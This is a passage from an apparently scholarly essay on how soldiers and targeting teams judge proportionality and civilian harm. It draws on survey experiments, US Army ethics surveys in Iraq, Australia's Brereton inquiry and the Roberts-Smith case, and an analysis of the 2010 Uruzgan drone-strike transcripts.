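The suggested threshold for reliability was a group score of no more than 1. The American officers scored 5.43 for the headquarters, the worst result in the experiment, which puts their median at about 175 deaths (950 / 5.43). Every group scored above 1, so the Israeli officers' median must have been below 83. Academics from outside the United States came closest to the threshold, with 1.15 for the headquarters.

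In *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article about the experiment, Statman said that Israeli officers were far less tolerant of civilian casualties than "their international counterparts", but the only foreign officers in the experiment were Americans. In the survey experiments reported in *Inconstant Care*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino found that Israeli citizens were more likely than American or British citizens to prefer protecting their own soldiers over foreign civilians, so it can't be assumed from the officers' answers that Israelis in general give more weight to foreign civilians.

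The difference between the armies fits the group thesis. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan point out that American and Israeli officers learn the same rule but apply it differently, so something besides the text of the rule must explain the gap. The spread of answers within each army does not fit the thesis. Neither does the finding that officers with and without combat experience gave much the same answers, since taking part in war should bring people closer to a standard that exists in its practice. That finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because an infantry officer who has fought for years may never have sat on a targeting board.

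### Why the officers disagreed

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that armed forces have no shared standard for how many civilian deaths a target is worth. Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the missing standard as a coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths, and said, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". Sloane likewise calls proportionality a "singularly subjective and indeterminate legal standard". The legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer, replying to the study in the Hebrew report, traces part of the disagreement to conflicting moral intuitions. Some people object to any attack that will kill civilians, and others would accept any number of deaths if the military advantage were great enough.

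Yet Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan report that officers and academics agreed about extreme cases, where an attack would kill very few civilians for a great advantage or very many for a small one. They suggest that the drafters of the treaty may have had only the worst cases in mind when they wrote "excessive". If so, armies agree on the extremes but have no common standard for the wide range of cases between them. An officer posted away from her unit would then lose little of her ability to judge close cases, because her colleagues had not agreed on them. An engineer who wanted to build the army's standard into a machine would have no standard to copy for those cases, and would have to choose a number that no group had endorsed.

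The scenarios may instead have left out what a shared standard needs to work on. Suppose that every officer in an army allows civilian deaths in proportion to the military advantage:

N = k × A

Suppose that N = kA, where N is the highest number of deaths an officer will allow, A is the advantage she expects, and k is an exchange rate that all officers share. One officer may picture the headquarters as a bunker whose loss would end the war in a week, while another pictures an office block that the enemy could replace by evening. If the first expects ten times the advantage, she will name ten times as many deaths, even with the same k. Kremnitzer thinks that participants also assessed the advantage differently, and that this was a further source of their disagreement. The test of sensitivity cannot show whether officers share the same k, because dividing an officer's number for the headquarters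 by her number for the air base cancels it. A strict officer and a lenient one can therefore pass the test equally well.

Asking for a maximum may also have been the wrong way to find a tacit standard. On Collins's theory, practitioners can apply such a standard without being able to state it in full, and asking for a number requires them to state it. Fluent English speakers would give very different answers if asked for the maximum length of a good sentence, but they would agree about most actual sentences. A better test would give officers twenty complete target files, each with an estimate of civilian deaths, and record which strikes they approve. If they agreed about the files but disagreed about the maximum, that would be good evidence that they hold a standard they cannot state. Until somebody runs such a test, this explanation is only a possibility, and its defenders could use it to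 excuse any amount of disagreement.

Officers on a targeting staff also do not normally decide alone, and their agreement may come from discussion rather than from anything each officer brings to it. Kremnitzer similarly wants experienced commanders, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges to work through the question together, and he suggests staged trials of different situations to make up for the lack of case law. These trials would produce precedents, so part of a standard developed through discussion would be written down.

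If deliberation is the source of agreement, several staffs from one army should agree more closely on a case than the same officers do when they answer separately. Researchers could then question each member alone about a new case. If the members still agreed, they would have learned a standard that they could probably take to another post. If they drifted apart again, the judgment would depend on the meeting. Agreement inside a staff would need careful interpretation, because a colonel who names a figure early may pull the others towards it, just as the mention of 30 deaths pulled the academics. None of the experiments described here had a staff decide together, so they neither support nor refute this explanation.

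The legal scholar Amichai Cohen, who also replied in the Hebrew report, doubts that the rule is meant to fix a number at all. He thinks civilians are protected by a commander's duties to gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most about its effects, and investigate afterwards. According to Cohen, international criminal courts have never convicted anyone simply because the harm to civilians was excessive, and their few convictions concerned attackers who had not taken all the precautions. His approach would make much of the judgment easier for outsiders to check, since a court can establish whether anyone warned the residents without sharing the staff's sense of what is excessive. But a commander who has taken every precaution must still decide whether to fire, and two careful commanders might decide differently.

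Three members of the original team later drew a more radical conclusion. *In Bello Proportionality* (de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) argued that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposed approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that starts from the character of the person who acts rather than from rules or consequences. On such a view, an observer would ask whether the commander decided as a conscientious person would, taking the expected deaths seriously and being honest about what the strike would achieve. An officer who would accept 40 deaths and one who would accept 150 might both meet this standard.

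This avoids demanding a number that nobody can supply, and it resembles the ideal commander of Wood and Rebera. It offers less to the people living near the headquarters, for whom 40 and 150 are very different outcomes. It also means that an army moving a decision elsewhere would have to preserve a way of forming officers rather than a shared limit. Officers are formed by practising under others who judge their conduct, so a virtue might depend on a community as much as a standard does. The experiment cannot help settle this, because it recorded answers and did not examine anyone's character.

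### Facts and politics in judgments of targeted killing

An earlier experiment used more detailed cases. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 Israeli legal experts to judge plans to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. About half were master's students in law, and the rest came from the public and private sectors. Each participant judged one of sixteen versions, which combined four purposes with four levels of risk to other people.

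Participants were 20 percentage points more likely to call the plan proportionate if its purpose was to prevent an attack rather than punish one. Moving the target's car out of a built-up area added nearly 24 points, and saying that the men could not feasibly be captured added about 14, though that result was only marginally significant. Other facts made no clear difference, including the severity of the attack that the killing would prevent. This is odd, since preventing that attack is a large part of what the plan would achieve. The researchers say their wording or sample size may explain it.

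The participants' politics mattered more than any single fact. The probability of judging a plan proportionate was 91 per cent for hawks, 78 per cent for people in the centre and 52 per cent for doves. Changing the facts shifted the judgments of hawks and doves by similar amounts, so the lawyers seem to have started from different positions and adjusted in the same direction. The researchers could not assign political views at random, so the link is a correlation, and other traits associated with being a hawk could explain part of it.

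All of these people had legal training and lived under a 2006 Israeli Supreme Court judgment that sets out how to assess targeted killing. Under the international rule, the only question is whether the harm is excessive. The Israeli court also asks whether the goal is worthy, whether the plan will achieve it and whether a less harmful plan would do. About three quarters of the plans passed the test of excessive harm alone, but only about half passed all the steps. The influence of politics was no weaker under the longer test and, if anything, slightly stronger. The fuller written procedure therefore made these lawyers more cautious but did not bring their judgments closer together.

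The result also raises a difficulty for the group thesis. If people who share a profession and a country still divide by political camp, anyone who locates the standard in "the community" has to say which community, and a targeting staff may contain members of several. According to PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026), political views also shaped the highest number of unintended civilian deaths that Israelis and Americans outside the professions would accept in a strike on a military headquarters. Lawyers who assess a plan on paper are not targeting practitioners, though, and officers who work together for months may let their politics affect their judgments less.

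### Identifying aircraft with advice

Researchers know the right answer when they ask people whose aircraft is in a picture, unlike when they ask them to judge proportionality. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from an earlier survey in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

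Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with immediate feedback, they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each picture and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, described to participants as either extensively tested or still in testing.

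The cadets were much less likely than the public to accept a mistake from the algorithm. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues then looked only at trials in which the algorithm was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and trust in and knowledge of artificial intelligence. The predicted error rate was 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

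Cadets and the public rejected correct advice from the algorithm at nearly the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. The researchers note that some of these people may have trusted their own answer without distrusting the algorithm in particular. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the source of the advice was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the source was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference to them. The public changed its answers about equally often in all these conditions.

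The cadets therefore differed from outsiders, as the group thesis predicts, but a group standard is not needed to explain their advantage. The correct answer depends on the shape of the aircraft's wing tip, and it would be the same whatever West Point's habits were. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Cadets could ignore bad advice because they could often see the answer for themselves. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five rounds give only a rough measure of a person's skill.

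Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education made the difference but say they cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets had also not yet led a unit. If their education is the cause, people can learn a useful part of discrimination in a classroom before they join the community that will use it.

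### Stopping a shot

A soldier may shoot someone he recognises as a civilian because he began to pull the trigger before he had finished looking. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) studied this kind of error in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*. They measured several mental abilities and compared them with how often each participant hit civilians in the simulation.

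The participants who hit more civilians were worse at stopping a response they had already begun, rather than more eager to shoot. When the researchers trained participants to stop such responses, civilian hits in the simulation fell. This is better evidence of cause than the comparison between cadets and the public, because the researchers changed the ability and saw the errors change.

People made this improvement without a unit, a shared history or a sergeant's approval. The ability is somatic in Collins's sense, so when an army moves the individual, this part of discrimination moves with him. However, the training makes someone better at not shooting people he has recognised as civilians, and does not teach him to tell whether the man with the spade is one. Hits in a simulation also may not predict what the same person does when a real opponent can shoot back, or how long the benefit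 lasts.

### What a case on paper takes away

Researchers use scenarios because two hundred officers never have to judge the same strike in war. In a scenario, researchers can change one fact, such as a car's location, and attribute any change in the answers to it. But nobody dies if a participant is wrong, and the researchers who ran the targeted killing experiment warn against extending its results to real decisions. They guess that it understates the influence of facts and overstates that of politics, since people should attend more closely to the case when the consequences are real. This is plausible, but fear for one's own troops could push judgments the other way.

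Officers' disagreement on paper is hard to interpret because it may come from their standards, from what they imagine about the headquarters, or from having to invent a limit that they never need to name in their work.

An officer answering a questionnaire is also in the same position as one posted alone. She has the rule, her training and her memory of past cases, but no analyst to tell her what the headquarters does and no lawyer to question her number. The wide spread of answers is therefore fairly direct evidence of what individual officers retain when they leave a staff, which does not seem to include a common limit in close cases. To learn whether they had one while they worked together, a researcher would have to put the same cases to whole staffs.

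## What soldiers report: surveys and official inquiries

In the experiments, people judged imaginary strikes alone and didn't have to face colleagues afterwards. In 2006 and 2007, the US Army asked its soldiers in Iraq what they had done to civilians and whether they would report a comrade who mistreated one. According to the group thesis, a unit's standard consists largely of what its members accept from one another and correct in one another. A rule that soldiers won't enforce on a friend may therefore play little part in the unit's standard, even if it is in every handbook.

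### Who would report a comrade

The Army had been sending Mental Health Advisory Teams to Iraq since 2003 to study how its troops were coping. For the fourth visit, commanders in Iraq also asked for questions about ethics. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006 (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). About 10 per cent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant or damaged Iraqi property. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect (JURIST, 2007, *US Iraq commander 'concerned' by ethics survey results condoning abuse*).

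Accounts differ on how many soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Karama's *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007), a repost of a Reuters story, gives 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), published in The Lancet, gives 581 of 1,320 soldiers, or 44 per cent. Both figures for soldiers could be right if about 260 soldiers skipped the question, since 581 is 55 per cent of 1,056, but neither account explains the difference.

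The duty to report violations of the law of war was already written into the ten short "Soldier's Rules" that the U.S. Army teaches all its members. The rules also require soldiers to do their best to prevent violations. Anyone can learn these rules in a few minutes, so a lack of explicit knowledge is unlikely to explain the answers.

The answers don't mean that soldiers approved of killing civilians. A soldier may think a comrade has done something terrible and still prefer to deal with it inside the squad, or fear what happens to people who inform. In one brigade the Army surveyed in 2007, 34 of 397 soldiers had seen a member of their unit mistreat a non-combatant, and 20 had stopped one from doing so. The 20 may not all be among the 34, but some soldiers were correcting others in a brigade where most did not say they would report anyone.

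Harben reports that soldiers who had seen a lot of combat, were very angry or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants. The team also found that good sergeants were the key to soldiers' mental health. It asked, for instance, whether leaders treated everyone fairly and took the same risks as their soldiers. Because this finding concerned mental health, it does not establish that well-led soldiers treated civilians better.

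A fifth team put the same questions to about 2,200 soldiers in the autumn of 2007. According to the U.S. Army Medical Command's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), these soldiers had seen less combat than those surveyed the year before, and they rated their leaders, their units' cohesion and their ethics training more highly. Even so, misconduct was largely unchanged, but fewer soldiers said that their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to get a job done. Willingness to report a comrade stayed the same or fell.

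This is hard to reconcile with the view that better instruction and closer units are enough to produce restraint. Cohesion may even discourage reporting, because a soldier in a close squad loses more by informing on one of its members. The survey cannot confirm this explanation, since it compared averages for the whole force, not close units with loose ones.

### An ethics course in the middle of a deployment

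The flat results led the commander of an American division in Iraq to order a course for everyone under him. A team led by the division's psychiatrist, with a lawyer, a surgeon, a personnel officer and a chaplain, wrote it in October 2007. It lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used clips from feature films. In a clip from *Platoon*, soldiers rage through a village, and in one from *Black Hawk Down*, a soldier has to decide whether a child is a fighter.

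Officers taught it by what the Army calls chain teaching. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught those below them, until every soldier had discussed the clips in a small group with people he had fought beside. Each leader had a script of questions and was to connect them to problems the unit was facing.

Warner and colleagues compared two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The first was 397 soldiers who had answered the Army's 2007 survey three to four months into a fifteen-month deployment. The brigade took the course between December 2007 and January 2008. Three to four months later, the researchers invited 500 soldiers to answer the same questions, and 421 agreed. Both surveys were anonymous. The first two columns of figures show results from the Army's surveys of soldiers across Iraq.

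| | Across Iraq, 2006 | Across Iraq, 2007 | Brigade before the course | Brigade after the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in the sample | 1,320 | 2,195 | 397 | 421 |
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 37% | 34% | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property when it was not necessary | 13% | 14% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant when it was not necessary | 6% | 6% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
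| Said their unit "modified" the rules of engagement | 11% | 8% | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent one | 44% | 41% | 41.6% | 64.4% |

The change in willingness to report and the falls in insults and damage to property are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The share who would allow torture to save a soldier's life also fell, from 38.8 to 27.3 per cent. The results closest to the use of force are the weakest, since the drop in hitting and kicking and the small changes in how units treated the rules of engagement could be due to chance.

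Combat was again the best predictor of misconduct. Warner and colleagues scored each soldier's combat experience from 0 to 45, and allowed for rank, age, mental health and time spent off base. Each extra point then multiplied the odds that a soldier had hit someone or damaged property by about 1.07. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base scored about 11 points higher on average than the rest, and

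1.07¹¹ ≈ 2.1

so their experience of combat alone would roughly double the odds. Post-traumatic stress disorder, which people often blame for such behaviour, made no difference once the researchers allowed for combat. Only 28 soldiers admitted to this kind of misconduct after the course, so these estimates are rough.

### Three other explanations for the improvement

The general had ordered the course for every brigade in the division, so there was no comparable group without it. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not randomise, and other things had changed by the second survey.

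It took place ten to twelve months into the tour, and the U.S. Army Medical Command had found that misconduct tends to decline in the last four months of a deployment. Warner and colleagues reply that, over the tour as a whole, longer service was associated with more misconduct and less willingness to report it.

The fighting may also have eased. Half the sample had come under attack during the deployment by the first survey, and 51 per cent had by the second, roughly seven months later. Since the questions about misconduct covered only the latest three months, quieter months could explain part of the fall in reported misconduct. Warner and colleagues treat the two samples as having seen comparable combat, and the figures are not enough to tell whether the fighting eased. The share of soldiers who had felt threatened without being able to respond fell from 30 to 23 per cent. A total for the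 whole deployment should not fall, so some soldiers may have answered only for recent weeks.

Quieter months would not obviously make soldiers more willing to report their friends. The main worry about that result is that the course had taught them which answer their leaders wanted. Anonymity should have reduced the pressure to give it, but there is a small sign that soldiers were agreeing with statements regardless of their content. More than half agreed with each of nine statements about the course. Eight were neutral or favourable, but the ninth was that the course gave the impression that all soldiers commit ethical violations.

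The questions also left each soldier to decide which damage or blows were "not necessary". If the course made him stricter about this, he would admit to more misconduct for the same behaviour, and the real improvement could be larger than the reported one. If he had come to think that breaking down doors was usually necessary, he would admit to less, and the real improvement could be smaller.

### What ninety minutes can change

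If the improvement was real, a course that works in an afternoon seems to count against the group thesis. If people absorb restraint only by living and working in a unit, a script and a disc of film clips should not be able to change it. The division's staff wrote the lesson down and sent it to thousands of soldiers, which is close to separating a standard from the people who practise it and putting it in a text.

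But the course added little to what soldiers already knew about the rules. Many of them may not have known what to expect of one another, such as whether the sergeant would support a private who reported a friend. When a sergeant tells his squad that he expects them to report, each soldier learns what he expects and that everyone else has heard it. A private who had kept quiet because he assumed he would be alone now has some reason to think he would not be. Expectations can change quickly in this way. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in one night in 1967, and it worked because every driver knew that the others knew about the change.

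Warner and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. They doubt that the particular clips mattered and think that discussion by leaders produced a "cultural change" in the units. This is an interpretation, because they did not test the course without the leaders. A better test would give the same disc to similar companies, some taught by their own sergeants and others by visiting instructors. If the visitors did just as well, the material itself would be responsible for the effect, and an army could send it anywhere. If they did much worse, an army could copy the script, but each unit would still need someone whose opinion the soldiers cared about.

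On the present evidence, the study fits a modest version of the group thesis, in which whether soldiers enforce a standard depends on their unit. It gives little support to the stronger claim that nobody can put the standard into words, since the rule against kicking farmers is easy to state. Two of the clips did raise judgments that are hard to state, the one about the child and one from *Three Kings* in which soldiers cannot decide how to deal with possible enemies. But the survey did not test whether soldiers became better at making such judgments.

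### Formal rules and informal norms

The International Committee of the Red Cross has changed its view of how armies come to respect the law. Its 2004 study, *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, advised commanders to rely on clear orders, training and punishment, and gave little weight to appeals to fighters' moral convictions. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) drew on research in the Australian and Philippine armies and among armed groups in countries including Mali and South Sudan. It still supported rules and punishment, but concluded that restraint lasts longer when fighters regard it as part of who they are.

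Fighters get their sense of themselves partly in classrooms and partly from their peers, through things like initiation rites and marching songs. An instructor may teach recruits to respect civilians, and an older soldier may make them laugh at the idea the same evening. Where a group has no strong chain of command, its members may take their limits from elders, religious leaders or the communities they come from. The Red Cross therefore wants its staff to find out who influences fighters before deciding whom to talk to.

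This supports the idea that groups hold standards collectively, but it also gives outsiders a way to influence those standards. If a village elder can set limits for young armed men who never attend a class on the Geneva Conventions, the relevant community includes more than the people who fight.

Formal instruction seems to matter too. In *Combatant Socialization and Norms of Restraint* (2022), the political scientist Andrew Bell surveyed American officer trainees at West Point and in the Army's training programme at ordinary universities. More intensive instruction in the law and ethics of war was associated with stronger support for restraint towards civilians. The trainees had not yet led anyone in combat, where Warner and colleagues found conduct at its worst, so their answers are better evidence of what teaching can instil than of how long it lasts.

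### The Australian inquiry

When the Red Cross published its 2018 report, soldiers from one of the two state armies it had studied, Australia's, were already under official inquiry. The Australian army had hired a sociologist, Samantha Crompvoets, to study the culture of its special forces, and soldiers had described unlawful killings to her. In 2016 the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force opened an inquiry under Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general who could compel witnesses to answer.

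In November 2020, Brereton found credible information that special forces soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 Afghans, and found that none of them had died in the heat of battle. AP's *Decorated Australian veteran remains behind bars on Afghan war crime charges* (2026) describes the dead as prisoners, farmers and other non-combatants. "Credible information" is grounds for a criminal investigation but falls well short of proof. The soldiers did not defend themselves before Brereton as defendants would in court, and his findings are not convictions.

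Brereton found credible information that some patrol commanders had initiated junior soldiers by telling them to shoot a prisoner, so that they would achieve their first kill. Soldiers called this practice "blooding". Someone then placed a "throwdown", a weapon or radio carried for the purpose, beside the body, and the patrol agreed on a story for its report. A code of silence discouraged anyone from talking.

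According to Brereton, throwdowns probably began as a way to avoid questions when soldiers had shot a man in good faith and he turned out to be unarmed. Soldiers later used them to hide deliberate murder. The original practice was dishonest, but a newcomer might well have thought it forgivable because it protected someone who had made an honest mistake. He would already have seen his seniors do it by the time it was used to hide a murder.

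All this resembles the way a good unit trains people. An experienced man shows a newcomer what to do, in a real situation and in front of the others, and the newcomer's standing depends on how he responds. A soldier who had just passed a gruelling selection course, and whose career depended on his patrol commander, had strong reasons to trust him in the way Polanyi thought every apprentice must. Socialisation of this kind can teach a man to hold fire or to shoot a bound prisoner.

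In a comparable American case, a court-martial convicted First Sergeant John Hatley of murder in 2009. He had killed, and influenced others to kill, four unarmed detainees near Baghdad in the spring of 2007. A first sergeant is the senior sergeant of a company, so when a course is taught down the chain of command, younger soldiers would hear the opinion of a leader like him.

### What courts have found, and what they have not

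Much of the public argument about the Australian killings concerns Ben Roberts-Smith, a former Special Air Service Regiment (SAS) corporal who holds the Victoria Cross, Australia's highest award for bravery. He sued newspapers that had accused him of murder. In 2023 a judge found that there was substantial truth to allegations that he had killed several unarmed Afghans (Report, *Top Australian soldier charged with war crimes to remain in jail*, 2026). The judge applied the civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. Roberts-Smith lost his appeal in 2025.

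Police arrested Ben Roberts-Smith in April 2026. AP reports that prosecutors laid two charges of war crime murder and three of aiding or abetting it, over five deaths in three villages in Uruzgan province in 2009 and 2012. They allege that he shot prisoners himself or had a subordinate do so. Meta.mk's *Пет обвиненија за убиство, австралискиот војник Бен Робертс-Смит се суди*, a Macedonian report citing the BBC, adds that the prosecution describes one of the killings as the blooding of a junior soldier. The prosecution also alleges, according to the report, that a radio left by one body and a grenade thrown after two other deaths were used to disguise what had happened.

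No criminal court has tested these allegations, and Roberts-Smith denies them all. He told a radio interviewer in October 2026, "I didn't bloody murder anyone" (The New Daily, 2026, *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues*). *Ben Roberts-Smith breaks silence to slam AFP over dramatic Sydney Airport arrest* (Henry and Dowling, 2026) reports that his lawyers have considered asking a court to halt the case on the ground that publicity has made a fair trial nearly impossible.

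Australia's most decorated living soldier is only the second Australian veteran of Afghanistan to face a war crime charge. Brereton had recommended that police investigate 19 people. The special investigators who took over the work say progress is slow because they are looking into dozens of alleged killings in a war zone 9,000 kilometres away and cannot reach the scenes or the physical evidence, as LiFO's *Ο πιο παρασημοφορημένος εν ζωή στρατιώτης της χώρας κατηγορείται για εγκλήματα πολέμου* (2026) reports.

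### Can a wider community correct the unit?

Defenders of the group thesis can say that a newcomer who refuses to shoot a prisoner is following the standard of a wider group, as Hugh Thompson was at My Lai. The newcomer's patrol was part of a regiment, an army, a legal system and a nation, all of which forbid killing prisoners.

The throwdowns support this reply. A soldier who plants a weapon on a body knows that someone else will think the killing wrong, and knows what evidence that person will look for. The soldiers Brereton described had therefore not simply learned a different idea of a lawful target, since they must have understood the wider standard well enough to fake compliance with it.

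But the same trick shows how weak correction from outside can be. An officer who checked a report against a photograph of a dead man with a radio would have had no reason to object, because the patrol controlled nearly everything its superiors would learn about the killing. A wider community can have a good standard and still lack the facts it needs to apply it.

Correction also came late. Prosecutors charged Roberts-Smith seventeen years after the first death in the charges, which occurred in 2009. Even without a cover-up, the American response to the 2006 survey took more than a year to reach the troops. General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, said in May 2007 that he was drafting a memo on preventing abuse, but the survey that autumn found little change. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), which responded to the Senate's request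 for a plan to improve ethics training, went to Congress in August 2008, 22 months after the survey ended. The one measured improvement came from a general who made unit leaders do the correcting, so the wider military community acted through the soldiers' own units.

The nation is probably the least reliable of the wider communities around the patrol. The Walsroder Zeitung's *Ben Roberts-Smith* (2026) reports that Roberts-Smith has become an icon of the Australian right, and that the national war memorial still displays his medals and uniform. This may mean that many Australians reject the rule against killing prisoners, but it's at least as likely that they don't believe he broke it. In the civil case, his lawyers argued that the alleged killings were lawful acts of combat or had never happened, not that soldiers may shoot prisoners. The opposition leader's demand that the government pay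 the legal costs of accused veterans is also consistent with the rule, since a fair trial requires a defence.

The criminal trial, if it goes ahead, will test how far outsiders can apply a military standard. Roberts-Smith told an interviewer that his side would explain to the jurors what they didn't understand about the military, and that the jurors would then see the holes in the evidence. He and the prosecution both assume that twelve people who have never served can learn enough in a courtroom to judge what happened in an Afghan compound. That assumption is reasonable for the ban on killing prisoners, because the rule is short and the hard questions are about facts.

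Some of the correction also came from insiders. Soldiers talked to Crompvoets and then to Brereton, and members of the regiment gave evidence on both sides of the defamation case. The SAS association has acknowledged that some may now have to testify against former comrades. Turner would expect such variation within a unit, since its members have different histories and habits. These soldiers are harder to explain if the unit has a single shared standard, unless they were holding their comrades to the standard of the army or the law.

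The reply from wider communities therefore works best where the standard is explicit. A judge in Sydney, or a reader of the Soldier's Rules, can say without having served in the regiment that shooting a bound man is murder. Suppose instead that a patrol once fired on men with spades only when it was 90 per cent sure that they were laying bombs, and slowly came to fire when it was 60 per cent sure. Nobody would need to plant evidence, the reports would be honest, and a reviewing officer who had picked up the same habit on his own tours would approve them. An outsider would struggle to say how sure the patrol ought to have been, and might not notice that its threshold had changed.

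## Recordings and field studies of targeting teams

Soldiers who answer surveys or testify to inquiries report only what they remember and are willing to admit. A cockpit recording preserves what a crew said while it was still deciding, including remarks that nobody would repeat to an investigator. If a team's sense of how much certainty is enough can shift without anyone noticing, a recording is one of the few ways an outsider might detect the change.

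### How researchers study a recording

Most researchers who work on such recordings are sociologists in a tradition called ethnomethodology, which Harold Garfinkel founded in the 1960s. They study the methods people use to make their actions understandable to one another. They go through the talk line by line and ask what each remark answered, what it allowed the next speaker to take for granted, and whether anyone challenged it.

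*Unprofessional vision?*, by Elsey, Holder and colleagues, takes up a debate about "professional vision", the anthropologist Charles Goodwin's term for a trained way of seeing. Goodwin studied the first trial of the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King. A bystander's video of the beating had shocked the country, but expert witnesses for the defence took the jurors through it in small steps and taught them to see King's movements as threats, and the jury convicted no one.

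Targeting teams suit the method because their members often sit thousands of kilometres apart. They cannot point at a figure on the ground, so they have to tell each other what they think it is.

### Four hours over Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team and about thirty Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, to look for a bomb factory. The village was deserted, and intercepted radio messages called on Taliban fighters to prepare an attack. The crew of an American gunship had found vehicles a few miles to the north, driving towards the village.

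The gunship's cameras could not show whether the passengers had weapons, so its crew asked for a Predator drone. The drone's crew, at an air base in Nevada, followed the vehicles for almost four hours. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages. The drone's pilot passed information by radio to an air controller in Khod, who worked beside the ground force commander. At 08:46 two helicopters destroyed the vehicles on the commander's authority.

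Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, they included students returning to university, men hoping to find work in Iran and people on their way to medical appointments. American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages named 23.

*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official record of the night's radio messages and cockpit talk, which the Los Angeles Times obtained under freedom of information law. Holder (2021) analysed this record in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, together with the 57 interviews from a military investigation led by Major General Timothy McHale.

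The controller judged the vehicles before the drone arrived, telling the gunship at 04:55 that they "are bad" and that his side would have to work on getting enough to engage. Holder finds no point in the transcript where anyone suggested the passengers might not be Taliban. The team instead discussed whether it had what the rules of engagement required, which in practice meant weapons, men of fighting age and movements that could count as a threat.

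When the crew could not see any weapons, the pilot explained that such men had taken to hiding them under their clothes. He treated the lack of visible weapons as a sign of concealment, which is a mistake in reasoning as well as a prejudice. Let p be the probability that the men are fighters, a the chance that the crew would have seen a weapon by then if they were, and b the chance that it would have seen one if they were not. After a search that finds nothing, the probability becomes

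p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the passengers are fighters, and that a search would reveal weapons 60 per cent of the time if they are fighters and 10 per cent of the time if they are innocent travellers. If the search reveals no weapons, the chance that they are fighters falls to about 51 per cent. If fighters hide their weapons so well that a search would reveal them only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 67 per cent. Concealment can make a search that finds nothing almost uninformative, but such a search makes the passengers more likely to be fighters only if innocent travellers are more likely than fighters to show weapons.

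Some apparent evidence did arrive later. When the passengers stopped to pray, both the crew and the screeners reported seeing weapons, and by the time the helicopters arrived, the targets had already been described as armed. These sightings were wrong, but the crew had some reason to believe them. Contrary observations had no comparable effect. The crew took the prayer itself as a mark of the Taliban. When the vehicles turned west, away from the village, the crew first blamed the road, then wondered with the controller whether the men were moving round to attack from the side or trying to avoid a fight. In both cases they assumed the men were fighters. At the time of the strike, the vehicles had been driving away for more than two hours and were at least 12 kilometres from the team.

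Certainty also grew as messages passed from unit to unit. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay that reconstructs the night minute by minute from the investigation file, reports that the screeners called one "possible weapon" at 05:34. Two minutes later, the log at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar recorded a positive identification of 43 to 55 people carrying weapons. The commander then asked for helicopters as a precaution, under a label that meant nobody was shooting yet. The aviation unit logged the request as "troops in contact", which normally means soldiers are exchanging fire, and its crews scrambled for an emergency. On the way, one of them described the target as 35 to 50 Taliban.

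### From "children" to "adolescents"

At 05:36 the screeners reported a child beside one of the vehicles, and soon afterwards they reported two children. The drone's sensor operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners should have written "possible child", and that they were quicker to report children than rifles. He then told the controller about a possible rifle and two possible children, although the screeners had used "possible" only for the weapon.

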